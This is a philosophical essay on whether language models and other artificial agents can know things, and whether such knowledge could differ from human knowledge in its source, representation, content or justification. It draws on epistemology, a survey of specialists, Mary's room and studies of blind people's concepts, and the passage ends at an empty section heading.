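# Could artificial agents have forms of knowledge unlike human knowledge?

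## What knowledge is, and four ways it could differ from ours

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what it takes to know something, where knowledge comes from, and how it differs from a lucky guess. Philosophers built the subject around people, who learn by looking, remembering, reasoning and listening to one another. Artificial agents are computer systems that answer questions, play games or carry out tasks. They now give correct answers in many of the same fields as people, but they come to do so in a very different way. A language model, for example, is a neural network that engineers train to predict the next piece of text, usually with further training to make it answer well. Whether such a system knows anything, and whether its knowledge would be of a kind that people lack, depends on what knowledge is.

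Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, some questions about platypuses. The model correctly answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs. But when asked whether mammals lay eggs, it answered no. On a strict reading, that answer implies that platypuses aren't mammals, since they lay eggs. When prompted to explain step by step, the model listed the features that platypuses share with other mammals and added that they count as mammals even though they lack some of the usual features.

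Whether the model knows that platypuses are mammals depends on the definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues conclude that it doesn't under a definition that rules out holding anything that conflicts with the belief, and that it does under one that requires a true belief with a sound rationale. A schoolchild might well give the same four answers, since "mammals don't lay eggs" is a useful rule of thumb, and few teachers would conclude that the child had never learned what a platypus is. The example shows that people can agree on every answer a machine gives and still disagree about whether it knows, though it doesn't measure what current systems can do. Researchers disagree sharply. Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul have proposed that language models have instrumental knowledge, Paul's term for knowledge that consists in using an instrument reliably and successfully on a defined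 task. Goddu, Noë and Thompson object in *LLMs don't know anything* that this treats a model as an agent.

### Three kinds of knowledge

The verb "to know" has several meanings. Propositional knowledge is knowing that something is the case, for example that Turin is in Italy. Know-how is the ability to do something reliably, such as playing the piano or making a pie, whether or not one can say how. Knowledge by acquaintance, such as knowing what red looks like, comes from direct experience of a thing.

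Philosophers disagree about whether know-how is a kind of factual knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives an example that suggests it is not. A swimming instructor points at someone in the pool and truthfully tells a beginner that the beginner could swim that way too. The beginner believes it and now knows a fact about how to swim, but still can't swim. Gilbert Ryle, who made the distinction famous in 1949, also argued that reducing know-how to factual knowledge leads to a regress. If doing something intelligently always required consulting a fact first, then consulting that fact, which can also be done well or badly, would require consulting another, and so on without end. Ryle's opponents reply that people often act on a fact without stopping to consult it, as when someone turns a doorknob to leave a room. They hold that know-how is knowledge of facts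 that the skilled person grasps in a special, practical way, though critics find "practical way" obscure. The dispute affects how to describe machines. A program that plays chess superbly but never states anything seems to have only know-how, yet if Ryle's opponents are right, anyone who credits it with know-how must also credit it with some knowledge of facts.

Bertrand Russell used "acquaintance" in a narrower sense than the everyday one, to mean direct awareness of a thing, without any inference and without knowing any truths about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance vs. Description* sets out his account, which contrasts acquaintance with knowledge by description. For example, people today can think of Jack the Ripper only as whoever committed certain murders in London in 1888. Russell, like most philosophers who have used the notion, denied that anyone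 is acquainted even with the table in front of them, because a vivid dream could provide the same experience with no table there. That leaves only one's own experiences, such as a pain or a sensation of red. If acquaintance in this sense requires conscious experience, a system without experience has none, however many descriptions of red its training included.

### What it takes to know a fact

Most of the theory concerns propositional knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) starts from the traditional analysis, in which a person knows a proposition p exactly when p is true, the person believes p, and the person has justification for believing p.

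The truth condition is the least controversial. Many people felt sure in 2016 that Hillary Clinton would win the American presidential election, but none of them knew it, because she lost. The justification condition is meant to exclude luck. Someone who is convinced for no reason that a coin will land tails doesn't know that it will, even if it does.

Philosophers disagree about whether knowing something requires believing it. In an example from Colin Radford (1966), a man named Albert takes a quiz on English history, convinced that he knows none of it. He answers anyway, giving 1603 as the year of Queen Elizabeth's death, and gets that question and most of the others right. Radford held that Albert knows the date, since he evidently learned it once and never lost it, even though he doesn't believe his own answer. Others reply that Albert has a belief he is unaware of, or that he doesn't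 know the date.

Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a well-justified true belief can fall short of knowledge when only luck connects the justification with the fact. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara had described such a case around 770, in which thirsty travellers mistake a mirage for water, walk to the spot, and happen to find water there under a rock. Philosophers have since proposed many repairs to the analysis, but none has won wide acceptance.

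Philosophers also disagree about what justification is. Internalism is the view that a knower must have access to the reasons for a belief. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if the process that formed it mostly yields true beliefs, whether or not the believer can tell. Suppose Albert does believe that Elizabeth died in 1603, though he thinks he is guessing. His memory for dates is evidently good, so a reliabilist can say that his belief is justified. An internalist will object that he has no access to any reason for it. Much of the argument about machines depends on which view is right, because a machine's track record is often far easier to establish than its reasons.

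Specialists do not agree on a definition either. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 47% agreed with defining knowledge as justified true belief, and 62% agreed with a definition that requires knowledge to arise from intellectual virtue (roughly, from aiming at the truth and reaching it for that reason). 54% of the philosophers and 31% of the computer scientists said that the language models of the time did not know anything.

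### Where people get their knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five sources that can turn a true belief into knowledge: perception, introspection (noticing what is going on in one's own mind), memory, reason and testimony (learning something by being told it, in speech or writing). Schooling combines several of these, since a pupil takes the teacher's word for most things and then practises until some of them become skills.

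Nobody can show that these sources are reliable without relying on some of them. To check eyesight, for example, a person has to remember occasions on which it proved right, which means trusting memory and also trusting eyesight to have established what happened. A reliabilist may not object to this circularity. But it matters when someone demands that a machine's sources pass an independent test, because human perception has never passed a wholly independent one.

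Much human knowledge is also second-hand. People learn history, science, politics and much of what they know about one another from what others tell them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. Most people who know that Antarctica is cold have never been there. Philosophers still argue over whether testimony is a basic source of knowledge or reduces to perception, memory and inference, and over whether it can produce new knowledge or only pass it along. Either way, a machine's knowledge isn't alien just because it came from other people's words. Any difference would lie in how much of its knowledge comes that way, and in whether the machine has anything else to connect the words to.

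### How a neural network learns

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a neural network as layers of simple connected units. Each unit takes numbers x₁, x₂, … from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and applies a fixed function f to the sum, so its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …). The weights are the network's parameters. To train the network, engineers run examples through it, compute a number called the loss that measures how bad the output is, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the loss. After millions or billions of rounds, the network does the task well. The engineers choose the wiring, the examples and the loss, but they don't write the rules the finished network follows.

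The examples a language model trains on are pieces of text from its corpus, a body of text that can run to trillions of words. The text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), and training raises the probability of the token that came next in the text. After "To be or not to", a trained model might give the highest probability to "be". This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that continues any text plausibly but follows instructions poorly. Posttraining then uses sample conversations and answers ranked by people to make the model a helpful conversationalist.

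Training sets a network's parameters, which in ordinary use stay the same from one question to the next. A representation is an internal state that stands for something. In a network, it is a pattern of activation, a list of numbers that the network computes anew for each input. The model turns each token into such a list, and every layer revises the list based on the other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the list for "it" comes to contain information linking that word to "class".

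In self-play, a program plays a game such as chess or Go against copies of itself, the rules determine who won, and training adjusts the parameters to make winning moves more likely. This requires no human games. A network trained on text learns to predict what people wrote, whether or not it is true. Self-play trains on the results of games instead, so the program doesn't absorb people's mistaken beliefs about chess, or learn anything about the world outside it. The two methods can still lead to overlapping abilities. Millière and Buckner remark that there is no great mystery in a language model producing plausible chess moves if its corpus contained thousands of game transcripts.

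### Source, representation, content and justification

Two knowers can differ in how they acquired their knowledge (source), what form it takes (representation), what they know (content), and what makes it more than a guess (justification). These differences are separate, as an example of each shows, but people tend to conflate them when they call machine knowledge alien.

Knowledge can differ in its source alone. If someone copies the parameters of a trained network onto a second computer, the second system holds exactly what the first one holds, in the same form, and gives the same answers with the same reliability, but it has gone through no training of its own. No person could acquire knowledge this way, since a pianist, for example, can't hand over twenty years of practice by copying a file.

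A pocket calculator gets the same sums right as a pupil but holds arithmetic in a different form. The pupil remembers multiplication tables and carries digits, while the calculator has circuits that switch on and off. In 1981 Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine since nicknamed Blockhead that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each remark in a database of all possible exchanges. The example shows that we can't tell from correct answers alone, however many there are, what form the knowledge takes. Real language models don't work like Blockhead. Millière and Buckner point out that they memorise some passages word for word, but can memorise only so much and also produce text that isn't in the corpus.

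Knowledge can differ from ours in content alone. A weather archive might contain yesterday's noon temperature in ten thousand towns. No person knows all of those temperatures, but each came from an ordinary thermometer, is stored as a plain number, and is as trustworthy as any other thermometer reading.

Knowledge could also differ from ours in its justification, when the content is easy to understand but the grounds are more than a reader can survey. For example, the four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. The first accepted proof, from 1976, relied on a computer to check far more cases than anyone could comfortably work through by hand.

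The four are independent only in the sense that a difference in one does not guarantee a difference in another. In practice one often influences another. What a network trains on, for example, plausibly limits what it can learn, and perhaps how it stores what it learns. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that a model does nothing but predict tokens from the fact that it was trained to predict them. This inference draws a conclusion about representation and content from a fact about source alone. It also ignores posttraining, which optimises the model for other things.

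### A weak claim and a strong claim

The fourfold distinction separates two claims that often share a name. The weak claim is that machines know familiar things in unfamiliar ways. It requires a difference in source, representation or justification, but not in content. If machines know anything at all, the weak claim is not hard to support. A chess program that discovers through self-play a trap that grandmasters learned from books would be enough.

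The strong claim, that machines know things people could not know, requires a demanding kind of difference in content. The weather archive doesn't qualify, because anyone can look up any entry in it. "Could not" has two possible readings. It may mean that people could never have found the thing out unaided, in which case a machine might discover it and tell them, and they would then know it by testimony, like most of what they know. Or it may mean that people could not come to know it even with the machine's help. That reading excludes any fact that a machine can put into words people understand and can check. It leaves concepts that no person can form, skills that no person can acquire, and perhaps experiences that no person can have. Anyone who argues for such a case has to give evidence that the machine knows something real, even though they can't fully say what it is.

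## Whether a machine can know anything

The weak claim and the strong claim both assume that machines know something. Many philosophers deny this, and most of their reasons fit into one argument. Knowing that something is so requires believing it, and believing it requires understanding what it means, or at least having a stake in whether it is true. Present AI systems neither understand anything nor have a stake in anything, so they know nothing, however often their answers are right.

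In *The Epistemological AI Turn*, Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026) defend a version of this argument. They start from the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief and treat belief as the mental state of taking something to be true. They hold that machines have no mental states, and that crediting a language model with knowledge is therefore a category mistake. They propose calling the organised text that language models produce "knowledgeS", where the S stands for "simulated".

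Their conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because they set aside know-how and every rival to the traditional analysis of knowledge. They acknowledge that one rival, reliabilism, would allow for knowledge in animals and machines. They also describe the traditional analysis as human-centred from the start. If that's right, it is unsurprising that machines fail to satisfy it.

### Does knowing require believing?

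Albert, the quiz contestant who didn't believe his own correct answer, may be a case of knowledge without belief, but his case does little to show that machines can know things. He presumably believed the date when he first learned it, and he still believes thousands of other things. At most, his case shows that a believer can know something he doesn't currently believe, which leaves open whether something that has never believed anything can know.

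Timothy Williamson, more radically, treats knowledge as basic and uses it to explain belief, where the tradition does the reverse. As Fierro and colleagues summarise him, a belief is an attempt at knowing, so someone who believes that the tree in front of them is a sequoia acts as if they knew it. Knowledge is then presumably a successful attempt, which means that a model that knows something would also believe it. Treating knowledge as basic therefore doesn't let us ask what a model knows without also asking what it believes.

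Tacit knowledge is a better candidate for knowledge without belief in the ordinary sense. English speakers can tell that "furiously sleep ideas green colourless" is not a sentence, and many linguists explain this by crediting them with tacit knowledge of grammatical rules that they can't state and have never considered. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as Martin Davies defined it in 1990. Davies's definition has three constraints:

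- Semantic description: we can describe the system's states as being about something.
- Syntactic structure: those states have a structure that the system's processing responds to.
- Causal systematicity: where several of the system's answers follow a common pattern, a common cause inside the system produces them.

Causal systematicity rules out a mere list of separately stored answers. Suppose a model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, the city where the French government sits, and the place to fly to for a meeting in the French capital. If a single internal state produces all three answers, altering that state should change all three, whereas if the model has stored three unrelated strings of words, altering one will leave the others unchanged. Fierro and colleagues describe similar tests, in which researchers edit a model so that it names a new football team for Lionel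 Messi, then check whether it also gives a different league and country of residence for him.

Davies denied that neural networks could have tacit knowledge. Budding replies that features of the architecture of language models satisfy all three of his constraints, and she offers tacit knowledge as a framework for explaining and intervening on what models do. The framework seems well suited to that, but it does less to answer the sceptic, because none of the constraints concerns truth or reasons. For example, a model trained on horoscopes could meet all three with respect to astrology.

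### Understanding, and having something at stake

People believe many things they barely understand. A patient whose doctor diagnoses lupus believes that she has lupus, and most of us would say she knows it, even if she couldn't tell lupus from a dozen other diseases. She relies on doctors who can. (Whether text alone could connect a model to the world in a comparable way is the problem of grounding.) So if belief requires understanding, it can't require much, and the sceptic has to show that models lack even that.

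Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models have mental representations. They take one condition from each of the main philosophical theories of mental representation. A system's internal states should carry information about the world, and should have come to do so through some process of selection, like the one that shapes biological traits. The states should also help cause what the system does, mirror the structure of what they represent, and be used in familiar patterns of reasoning. Goldstein and Levinstein argue, mostly from research on models' internal activations, that models satisfy all five conditions.

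This is a sensible way to argue, because philosophers disagree about which of these conditions matters, and if a system meets all of them, we don't have to settle that disagreement first. But Goldstein and Levinstein concentrate on theories that explain representation in physical terms, and say little about those that tie it to conscious experience. Their argument won't persuade a sceptic who thinks that understanding requires consciousness, and I doubt that any study of activations could.

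Goddu and colleagues give the clearest version of the idea that belief requires a stake. They point out that a map has no destination to reach and an abacus has no debts to pay. Humans learn by taking part in the world and changing it in the ways they need and want to. An obvious objection is that people hold beliefs about matters in which they have no stake, such as the number of Neptune's moons. Goddu and colleagues could answer that belief requires being the kind of creature that can be harmed by its mistakes, whether or not it cares about a particular mistake.

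Training does not give a model a stake in being right, although changing the model's parameters after a bad answer looks a little like a penalty. Millière and Buckner describe a view on which being trained in this way can make a model's internal states represent the world, provided that training favoured those states because they contributed to accurate answers. Pretraining favours accuracy only weakly, since it rewards plausible text whether or not it is true, but later training can reward accuracy directly. Even strong selection, however, gives a thing a function without giving it anything to lose. For example, evolution shaped the heart to pump blood, but the animal suffers when the heart fails, not the heart itself.

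So if belief requires a stake, training probably doesn't provide one. But the requirement itself is questionable, because a patient so apathetic that nothing matters to him still knows what day it is and which hospital he is in. Someone could insist that he has a stake because he is alive. They would then need to explain why being alive matters for believing something, as opposed to caring about it.

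### Do present systems have beliefs?

Philosophers who study belief mostly work in one of two traditions. Interpretationists hold that to have a belief is to behave in ways that the belief best explains. Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state that represents something as true and plays the right part in producing action. Because both connect belief with action, Goldstein and Levinstein don't infer that a system has beliefs just because it has representations. A chatbot acts mainly by producing text, so they ask whether its text is stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of a goal. They think the behaviour of language models in games suggests the kind of planning that beliefs and desires make possible, but they don't think the evidence settles the matter.

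The main difficulty is that a model's output can change with the wording of the prompt. Fierro and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin", but completes "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". We would hesitate to say that a person who did this had any settled view about the German capital. Some models are more consistent than others, and a more consistent model would be a better candidate for belief.

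Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think we don't need to look for evidence inside the model. As Millière and Buckner report their argument, we are good at recognising when someone answers a question, and chatbots plainly answer questions. Only something with beliefs and intentions can answer a question, so chatbots have those too. But a sceptic can deny that chatbots answer questions in the sense the argument requires. We say that a vending machine "gives" change without inferring that it is generous. To accept the argument, we first need to know that "answer" means the same thing for chatbots as for people.

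Other philosophers do look inside. Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions that an internal state should meet before anyone calls it a belief:

- accuracy: it tracks the truth
- coherence: it fits logically with the model's other such states
- uniformity: the same method of decoding finds it across different subjects
- use: the model relies on it in producing its answers

They also tested probes, small classifiers that researchers had trained to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements used in training. A probe that had learned nothing would have been right about half the time, so these had learned to detect something other than truth, perhaps whether a sentence was a simple positive one of the kind found on Wikipedia. This counts against the probes more than against the models, because a probe could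 fail even if the model did represent whether statements were true.

David Chalmers suggests looking for "generalized" attitudes, states that serve some of the functions of human beliefs without sharing all their features. This would replace one yes-or-no question with several smaller ones that experiments can answer separately. Someone who thinks knowledge requires belief in the full human sense would still object, but it would be clear which missing feature they objected to.

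### Knowledge as the proper use of an instrument

Another approach describes a kind of knowledge that doesn't depend on belief in the full human sense. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) granted language models instrumental knowledge, defined by a set of abilities. They contrasted it with the "worldly" knowledge people ordinarily have. Paul developed the account further in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in January 2026. The main elements of her account are an instrument, an instrumental belief and a standard of reliability that she calls "proper use".

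These elements are easiest to understand alongside the traditional analysis. The instrument is what the knower uses to carry out a task. Instrumental belief replaces ordinary belief, and on a natural reading it is whatever state guides the use of the instrument in the case at hand. Proper use replaces justification. It means that the knower applies the instrument to the kind of task it suits, and that doing so mostly succeeds. The knower need not be able to give reasons, so the account is related to reliabilism.

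Worldly knowledge draws on a model of how things are and how they affect one another. A driver following a satnav can reliably reach the station, but one who knows the town can also get there when the bridge is closed and the satnav has no signal. Yildirim and Paul treat the difference between instrumental and worldly knowledge as one of degree, since instrumental knowledge can incorporate more or less of a world model. They suggest that how much of a world model a system acquires depends on a trade-off between the resources the model uses and the demands of the system's tasks, so a system that can do its tasks with shortcuts has little pressure to learn more.

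Paul's cases range from very simple animals to chatbots, and they are a good test of the definition. *C. elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long with some 300 nerve cells. It finds food by following chemical traces, turning more often when the scent weakens. The task is clear and the method works. If the worm's chemical senses count as an instrument, and the worm as their user, it has instrumental knowledge of where the food is. This knowledge doesn't require the worm to have any picture of its surroundings.

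The sphex wasp drags its paralysed prey to the mouth of its burrow, goes in to inspect, then comes out and pulls the prey inside. In an often repeated story, an experimenter moves the prey a few centimetres while the wasp is underground. The wasp drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again, and does the same each time the experimenter interferes. The standard of proper use accounts for this well, because the routine is reliable in the conditions it suits, and the experimenter changed those conditions by moving the prey. The wasp seems to lack the worldly knowledge that a burrow it checked a minute ago doesn't need checking again. An observer who saw only undisturbed wasps couldn't notice that this knowledge was missing.

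A thermostat is a harder case for the account because it performs a defined task reliably and successfully. If that is enough for knowledge, then nearly every working appliance knows something, and the term no longer picks out anything interesting. If it isn't enough, something other than reliability has to exclude the thermostat. One possible answer, contained in the definition, is that a knower has to use an instrument, and the thermostat is only the instrument that the householder uses.

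A chatbot might correctly describe the history and layout of Koraku-en, a landscape garden in Japan. On Paul's definition, it can have instrumental knowledge of the garden if it answers such questions reliably. A visitor who has walked round the garden could give many of the same answers, but could also work out which path to take back to the gate if the usual one were flooded. The chatbot might get that right too. Whether it has anything like the visitor's knowledge depends on whether it works out the route from some internal model of the garden or repeats what people have written about similar walks. The best way to tell is to ask it questions that nobody has written about.

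### Who uses the instrument?

When a language model predicts the next word, it isn't obvious what the instrument is or who is using it. If the user is the person at the keyboard, the model is an instrument like the thermostat, and the person has the knowledge. If the user is the model, it is presumably using its own parameters. But the parameters make up most of the model, and a model doesn't use itself just by running.

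Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish a language model, which assigns probabilities to words, from the chatbot that engineers build by sampling from it. This distinction suggests a third possibility, that the chatbot uses the model as a translator uses a dictionary. But the comparison is strained, because a translator already knows two languages, while the sampling procedure only picks a likely word, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

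The definition fits much better when a system has tools. Engineers use the word "agents" for systems that combine a language model with databases, memory and other programs. When such a system queries a database, reads the result and changes its plan, the user and the instrument are clearly separate. But this only shows instrumental knowledge of how to work a database. It doesn't answer the original question, which was whether the model knows the facts it can produce without tools.

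Goddu and colleagues think the knowledge simply belongs to the people who create and use the tool. In their view, language models carry out only our tasks, and the models' answers are relevant or true only by our standards. They also object to Yildirim and Paul's term "instrumental knowledge", which psychologists usually reserve for what an animal learns about the effects of its own actions, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever produces food.

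But a thing can carry out someone else's task and still know something. A guide dog works entirely for its owner's purposes and knows the way to the shops. So the objection holds only if models have no purposes at all. On Patrick Butlin's account, which Millière and Buckner discuss, a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs because they help to achieve a goal over several steps. Many systems built on language models arguably qualify, though most fall short of having desires, since designers set their goals for them. Leonard Dung thinks agency has several dimensions, and rates language models low on autonomy and on their power to affect the world directly. Millière and Buckner judge that these systems remain closer to passive tools than to actors that start things for themselves, which is a much milder claim than that they do nothing.

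Goddu and colleagues also argue in their letter that prediction can't amount to knowledge of causes. If coloured lights kept appearing on a wall in the order green, yellow, red, you could soon predict the next colour perfectly. But you couldn't learn from watching more repetitions that the light comes from a traffic signal outside the window, or that covering the signal would make the colours vanish.

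This is right about the lights, and a fair warning about any system that only observes. It applies less clearly to a model whose training data includes people's reports of what happened when they covered the signal. It applies even less to a system that acts, sees the results and adjusts, because that system is learning the effects of its own outputs, which is close to what psychologists call instrumental knowledge.

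Paul's position partly answers these objections. The two sides are closer on causes than the letter's title suggests. Goddu and colleagues themselves note that Yildirim and Paul called it "a leap of faith" to suppose that language models could acquire causal abstractions. Models might recover some worldly knowledge, but the case for instrumental knowledge doesn't depend on that.

The answer on agency is less complete. Defining knowledge by abilities, as in 2023, avoids having to show first that a model is an agent. Defining it as the *use* of an instrument raises that question again. The worm may be Paul's best evidence here. If it can use its chemical senses without plans or reasons, then using something doesn't take much agency. Goddu and colleagues could reply that the worm, unlike the model, is looking for food for itself. The disagreement would then again be about whether a knower needs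 to have something at stake.

### What specialists count as knowledge

The answer depends heavily on how knowledge is defined. Fierro and colleagues asked specialists to rate their agreement with each of five definitions on a scale from 1 to 5. In the table, "agree" means a 4 or 5 and "disagree" means a 1 or 2.

| Definition | What it requires, applied to a model | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
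|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | The claim is true and the model believes it, along with all that follows from it and nothing that conflicts with it | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| Justified true belief | The claim is true, the model is confident of it, and there is a rationale for it | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
| Knowledge as basic | The claim is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
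| Virtue | The model believes the claim, which is true, because it aims at the truth | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| Prediction | Believing the claim probably leads to true beliefs on related matters | 60% disagree | 31% agree, 36% disagree |

Survey respondents judged a simplified version of the true-belief definition. Taken strictly, the definition requires a knower to believe everything that follows from their beliefs, which nobody does, so people would know very little. For example, anyone who knew the rules of chess would also have to know whether White can force a win. The survey left this requirement out to keep the questions short. The "knowledge bank" definition is meant to represent Williamson's view, but as Fierro and colleagues formalise it, a model could know something false. Williamson holds that only truths can be known, so the philosophers' rejection of this definition may tell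 us little about what they think of his view. Fierro and colleagues also suspect that the word "useful" in the question about prediction put some people off.

Llama-3 failed the true-belief test on platypuses, but it passes the prediction test because its answer that mammals don't lay eggs is right about nearly all mammals.

Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 volunteers, whom they recruited through mailing lists and personal contacts. About 53 were philosophers and about 38 were computer scientists. Few in either group thought that only humans can know things (22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists), though the question didn't exclude animals. When asked whether the language models of the time knew anything, 11% of the philosophers (about six people) and 34% of the computer scientists said yes.

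More respondents were open to the idea that language models could know in theory. On this question, the share of philosophers saying no fell from 54% to 33%, and 24% said yes. Among computer scientists, 55% said yes and 21% said no. Some sceptics evidently thought the problem lay with the models they had seen, not with machines in general. Fierro and colleagues overstate the philosophers' support when they conclude that most scholars think language models have the potential to know in some sense, since fewer than a quarter of philosophers said so. Respondents also disagreed about whether the same definition of knowledge should apply to humans and non-humans. A third of the philosophers wanted a different definition for non-humans and 30% wanted the same one, while computer scientists favoured a different one by 44% to 34%.

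The virtue definition did best overall, but it covers two different ideas. For Linda Zagzebski, intellectual virtues belong to persons who aim at the truth, and they have knowledge when they reach the truth *because* of that aim. She imagines a conscientious judge who convicts a man on fabricated evidence. Someone then secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer, so the judge sentences the right man. The judge did everything well, but that isn't why he got the right result. If only persons have virtues, a machine can't know anything in this sense until it counts as a person. Ernest Sosa, by contrast, describes an intellectual virtue as a quality that helps its owner reach more truths than errors, and a machine could have such a quality.

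Sosa nonetheless thinks that there is more to knowing fully than animal knowledge, which is getting something right through competence. Reflective knowledge also requires a competent view of one's own competence. An archer may hit the target through skill and yet choose her shots badly, because she has no idea which ones are within her range. A model would be like that archer if it answered correctly through a reliable process but was just as ready to answer questions far outside the range where that process is reliable.

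To find out whether a model does better than that, researchers need to measure how confident it is. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street argue, in work that Millière and Buckner summarise, that the three main methods are unreliable. Asking the model how confident it is produces more text, which is subject to the randomness of text generation. Asking the same question many times and counting the matching answers gives results that vary with settings the user controls. Reading confidence from the model's probabilities confuses the probability of particular words with confidence in a claim, which could be worded in many ways. Until better measures exist, it will be hard to say whether any model has reflective knowledge. People often manage without it too, as most of us do when we recognise a friend's face across a street without thinking about how good we are with faces.

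## What can be learned from text without perceiving

A language model trained only on text has never seen, heard or touched anything it describes, so whatever it knows, if anything, it learned from words. Long before such systems existed, philosophers were asking how much words alone could teach. Their best-known example is Frank Jackson's Mary, a scientist who learns all the physical facts about colour from black-and-white books and televised lectures, without ever having seen colour.

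### Mary in the black-and-white room

Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, imagines a woman, Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned everything physical there is to know about the world from black-and-white books and from lectures on a black-and-white television. She knows which wavelengths reach the eye from a ripe tomato, what they do to the retina and the brain, and how this leads someone to say "red". Jackson thinks that when she leaves the room and sees a tomato, she learns what it is like to see red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* cites a survey in which 82% of respondents said that Mary would not know this while still in the room.

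Jackson used the example to argue against physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical:

1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. She doesn't know everything there is to know about them, because she learns something about them when she leaves.
3. So there are truths about people that the physical story leaves out.

He gave up the argument in the late 1990s, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*. But the example helps separate what words can teach from what they perhaps can't, whether or not physicalism is true.

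Mary can learn about more than wavelengths from her books. Jackson accepts that a lecturer could tell her that the experience people call "yellow" differs from the one they call "blue" nearly as much as white differs from black. With enough lectures of this kind, she could learn how similar all the colours are to one another, for example that orange is between red and yellow, and that pink is nearer to red than to green. She would still not have had the experiences being compared.

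Having the experiences wouldn't be enough either. Martine Nida-Rümelin imagines Marianna, who also grows up in black and white and then moves to a room with abstract paintings and brightly coloured chairs, but no bananas or pictures of the sky. Marianna has now seen blue, and she knows from her books that people call the sky "blue". But she can't tell which of the colours around her is the colour of the sky, because nothing yet connects what she has read with what she has seen.

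Philosophers disagree about whether Mary lacks a fact. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow say that she doesn't, and that seeing the tomato gives her only know-how, the ability to recognise, remember and imagine red. No book could have given her these abilities, just as no swimming instructor can make a beginner able to swim just by telling them true things. Jackson replies that Mary might look at her tomato, recall a lecture on scepticism, and start to worry whether other people's experiences are really like hers. She doesn't doubt her own abilities, so her worry must be whether she has learned a fact about other people. He admits that this doesn't prove his case.

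Earl Conee has another objection to the ability reply. Martha is very good at visualising shades that lie between shades she has seen. When someone tells her that cherry red is midway between burgundy red and fire red, she is able to imagine it, but she doesn't know what it is like until she does. Conee concludes that Mary gains acquaintance with red, which is neither knowledge of a fact nor a skill. Many physicalists prefer to say that Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way, like a man with amnesia who knows that John is in Amsterdam and then finds out that he is John.

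If Lewis or Conee is right, a system that learns only from text could in principle learn every fact about colour, and would lack only skills or acquaintance. If Jackson's original argument is right, it would also lack some facts. A few philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, think that someone with complete physical knowledge could work out how colours look. But no actual corpus comes close to containing complete physical knowledge, so even Dennett's view gives little reason to think that present systems could do this.

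### What people born blind know about appearances

People blind from birth are the nearest real counterpart to Mary. They talk much as sighted people do, although Aristotle's claim that nobody can think without mental images implies that they could think very little. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* cites evidence that their knowledge strongly resembles that of sighted people, even for objects and events that people typically learn about by seeing.

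Blind people's knowledge of colour isn't identical to sighted people's. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, Connolly and colleagues asked blind people to name the colours of fruits and vegetables. Most were very accurate, though a few were not. But the participants didn't use colour when they sorted fruits and vegetables into groups. Evidently a person can know that bananas are yellow without the colour mattering much to how they think about bananas.

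Kim and colleagues found something similar with animals. Blind and sighted participants agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. The two groups disagreed most about colour, although sighted people find colour the easiest feature to put into words. This suggests that blind people don't learn about appearance mainly by memorising descriptions. They seem to infer a good deal from the kind of animal, for example that a bat has fur because it is a mammal.

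*Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports a preregistered study in which researchers gave blind and sighted people words for animals, objects that people handle and objects that they don't. Participants conveyed each word with silent gestures in one task and listed its features in another. Blind participants produced relatively fewer gestures than sighted ones for animals and for objects that people don't handle, but the researchers found no such difference for objects that people do handle. Sighted participants also tended to string several gestures together, such as peeling a banana, eating it and outlining its shape, while blind participants typically made one. The researchers don't know why. In the listing task, blind participants gave fewer perceptual features for animals.

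The result for objects that people handle, such as bananas, is easy to explain, because blind people can learn by touch what others learn by sight. The result for animals is harder to explain, because few people have felt the shape of an animal such as a rhino.

Blind people's knowledge can differ from sighted people's without being deficient. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind and sighted people disagreed more about how similar two birds are, such as a crow and a dove, than about how similar two places are. But sighted adults in industrialised societies rely heavily on looks when they compare birds, while experts rely more on behaviour and ecology. The blind participants' brains also responded to living things in a specialised way, as sighted people's do.

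Language can teach people who can't see a lot about how things look, but this doesn't show that it could do the same for a system with no senses at all. A person born blind learns the word "larger" while handling large and small things, and can then apply it to elephants. A model trained only on text has never handled anything, and it is unclear how "larger" or any other word gets its meaning for such a system.

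### Symbols that lead only to other symbols

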